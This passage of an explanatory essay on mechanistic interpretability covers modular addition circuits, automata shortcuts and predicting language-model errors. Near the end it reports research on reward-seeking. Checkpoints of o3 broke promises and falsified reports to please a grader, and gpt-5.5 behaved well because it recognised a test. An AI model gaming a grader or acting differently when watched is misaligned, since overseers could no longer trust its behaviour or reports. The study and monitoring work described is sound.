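The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is at 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or pizza slice, contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons.

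This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formulas for the score that each method gives to a candidate answer c show the same weakness:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

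The extra factor in the pizza formula is 0 for numbers opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

The two networks compared in most detail differed in their attention. After a circle was isolated in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the score for the correct answer depended much less on the difference between a and b, as the clock formula predicts.

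Later work has weakened this example. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, for example, we can find the sum's remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Both are 2, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders. The networks' modulus, 59, is prime and can't be split up this way, so they use an approximate version. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and together the groups single out one number.

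McCracken and colleagues allowed that the clock and pizza circuits might differ in their details, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reject this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and found the same disc of midpoints in both the pizza and the supposed clock. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

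The scores that Zhong and colleagues measured did differ between the networks, and that difference needs explaining. But whether it amounts to a second algorithm depends on how finely we describe the computation, and the example no longer clearly supports the first claim.

GPT-2 and Pythia language models can both work out who receives an object, but earlier studies found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva's test for a shared algorithm gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 out of 1 within the families, but only 0.13 between them.

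### Three graphs for one task

The difference between processes is easier to see in tasks that seem to require many steps. Take a machine that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its state starts at 0 and flips each time it reads a 1, so on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 its states are 1, 1, 0, 1. The causal graph is a chain of identical parts:

```
       x1     x2     x3     x4
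       |      |      |      |
       v      v      v      v
s0 --> s1 --> s2 --> s3 --> s4
```

This machine is a finite automaton. A transformer could follow the chain with one layer per step, but it would need 100 layers for 100 inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that, for any finite automaton, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

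The trick is to combine instructions instead of states. A 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". The first two inputs together mean "flip", the last two mean "keep", and all four mean "flip", which turns the starting state 0 into 1. In this graph, all the lines point down:

```
x1    x2    x3    x4
  \  /        \  /
   m12        m34
      \      /
        m14
```

The graph still has a repeated part, because all three combinations follow the same rule. But the copies form a tree instead of a chain, and no node holds the state after three inputs. For 100 inputs, the tree needs only seven levels.

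Some automata allow an even shallower solution. Here, attention can add up all the inputs at once, and an MLP can then find whether the total is odd:

```
x1   x2   x3   x4
  \   \   /   /
      count
        |
    remainder
```

The counting network contains no chain of states, even if it has to give the state after every input. It then computes a separate count and remainder at each position, and none of these feeds into another. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, overwriting the second state in the chain with 0 changes the final state from 1 to 0. In the counting network, changing the second answer has no effect on the fourth, as in the program that computes each partial sum from scratch.

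Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs scored over 99% on new sequences of the same kind. These networks had too few layers to take one step per layer, so they must have used a shortcut. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that add up inputs evenly, as counting requires, but didn't work out each network's full algorithm.

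### How language models track rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these graphs inside the networks. They trained language models to track the order of a few objects through a list of rearrangements, much as Zhang and colleagues did with looped networks.

To tell the graphs apart, researchers changed the first rearrangement in the list, which changes the final answer. They then restored the original activations in one layer, from the start of the list up to some position, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model follows a chain, information about the first rearrangement moves along one position per layer, so the stretch they have to restore should grow at the same rate. If the model follows a tree, the stretch should double with each layer.

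Models of various sizes and designs showed no evidence of a chain. They learned either the tree or a variant that starts with a shortcut. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and the variant first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. With five objects, this rules out half of the 120 possible orders, and a tree then finds the right one among the rest.

Chance largely determined which of the two algorithms a model learned, but Li and colleagues could steer the result by first training the model on a related task. This strongly supports the first claim, because models with the same design and task learned different algorithms. The looped networks used a third algorithm, which worked from left to right.

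### When different processes give different answers

Knowing whether a program uses the summation loop or the formula doesn't help us predict its answers, because the two agree for every n. If two processes disagree on an untested input, at least one of them is wrong there. Trained networks are often wrong on some inputs, and knowing the process can let us predict which ones.

A counting network has to learn separately that 47 is odd and 48 is even, so it may fail on totals that it rarely saw in training. The chain has to handle only four cases, because the state and the next input can each be 0 or 1. All four occur in short sequences, so longer sequences introduce no new cases.

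Liu and colleagues predicted this weakness from their construction and then found it. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s, especially for totals that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. A recurrent network and a transformer trained to write out its intermediate states both stayed perfectly accurate in these tests. The networks differed in design as well as in algorithm, but we would expect counting to produce errors that depend on the total.

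Random testing could easily miss this problem. Only about one in 1.8 billion random sequences of 100 bits has 20 or fewer 1s, so a million tests would almost certainly include none. Someone who suspects that the network is counting can write such a sequence immediately.

Networks that use the same algorithm can also respond differently to further training. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on addition modulo 31. With standard training, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 neurons sharing the work equally. When they changed the training so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to about 254. Both versions used circles to add, and their accuracy on new sums was similar, at 99.8% and 97.6%.

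The researchers then trained the networks on subtraction. The networks that used fewer neurons learned it about twice as fast, largely because they could use their nearly unused neurons for the new task. The others were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Knowing only the algorithm wouldn't have helped predict either result, because the networks differed in how they spread it over their neurons.

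### Predicting mistakes from internal variables

These examples show that processes can differ, but they come from small or specialised tasks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism improves prediction in a general language model. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when they changed the form of the questions.

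In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a model must decide whether an item's price lies between two amounts. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. They found these variables by running distributed alignment search on questions in a familiar format.

Suppose the new question asks whether a price of 7 lira is between 5 and 9 lira. The model should compute that the price is below the upper limit. We can check this by copying the activations for that variable into a familiar question about a $12 item and a range of $5 to $9. The answer should change from "no" to "yes". This method, which Huang and colleagues call counterfactual simulation, predicts that the model will answer the new question correctly if such patches work reliably across many familiar questions.

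They compared it with several other methods. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer. Others train a probe to recognise correct answers from activations, either at the last token of the question or in the causal variables. Value probing measures how clearly a causal variable takes one of its possible values. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

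| Method | Familiar format | Different currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe on the last token fell from among the best methods in the familiar format to one of the worst in the new one, so access to a network's activations is not enough. The most reliable method was counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the variables still have the effects that the algorithm requires. It was best in eight of the ten changed settings across five tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

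This is good evidence for a limited form of the third claim. The method has to run the model on the new question before it can assess the answer, so it can flag a likely mistake but can't identify in advance which kinds of question will cause them. The choice of variable also matters. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

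### The same behaviour from different motives

Sometimes we want to know what a model is aiming at. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

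The model's causal graph has one variable for what the developers want and another for what the grader rewards, and the model's action depends on at least one of them. As long as the two variables have the same value, we can't tell from the model's actions which one matters, so we have to give them different values.

Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so they contained no AI behaviour for the models to imitate.

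They then tested the models, which came from an early and a late stage of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The models had to promise not to use a certain tool but could finish a coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
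| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where models could falsify reports, and in coding style choices unrelated to honesty. The way models handled conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less during training.

The experiment needed two opposing beliefs because when Højmark and colleagues changed only what one party wanted, models tended to infer that others wanted the same thing. To check the method, they trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but with a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader over users in three of the four tests.

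Training on documents is a much less precise intervention than patching an activation, because it changes many weights and we don't know exactly which variables it alters. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the results were reliable. So if the method detects no reward-seeking in a new model, the model may not be reward-seeking or the method may have failed.

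### The case for more behavioural testing

Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives without reading any activations in their main experiment. Liu and colleagues likewise showed the weakness of counting by changing the inputs. In the parity case, a theory of how the network works came first and led to the test. A defender of behavioural testing can still say that both results came from better tests, and that a tester could have tried longer sequences or unusual totals without any such theory.

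Behavioural testing also takes less work. Using the model's confidence requires generating the answer only once. Counterfactual simulation repeats the work for every familiar question that receives a patch, and someone must first propose an algorithm and find its variables. When little is known about the algorithm, the extra effort may not help much. On multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, confidence scored 0.810 in the familiar format and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. When Huang and colleagues added distracting text, counterfactual simulation did better, but only by 0.810 to 0.770.

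Mechanistic accounts can also fail on new inputs. In an instruction-following task, rephrasing the prompt lowered the score of counterfactual simulation from 0.919 to 0.772, and that of a probe on the causal variables from 0.940 to 0.650. Accounts of small networks may not carry over to large ones either. A network that learns only modular addition uses circles that fit its modulus. Llama instead uses its base-10 adder even for calculations with months, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) also notes.

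For most of what large models do, there is no complete account to test. Sun and Toneva point out that a search for the circuit behind next-word prediction may return the whole model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. They also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

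One such failure occurs when a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Adding more tests doesn't help if the model recognises those too. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, the language model gpt-5.5 had to choose between a coding style that users wanted and one that the grader preferred. It treated the choice as a test and picked the users' style. This is one reason the researchers changed a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

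Internal measurements can help here even without a full causal graph. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of its activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers also intervened against the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which shows that the representation was affecting what the model did.
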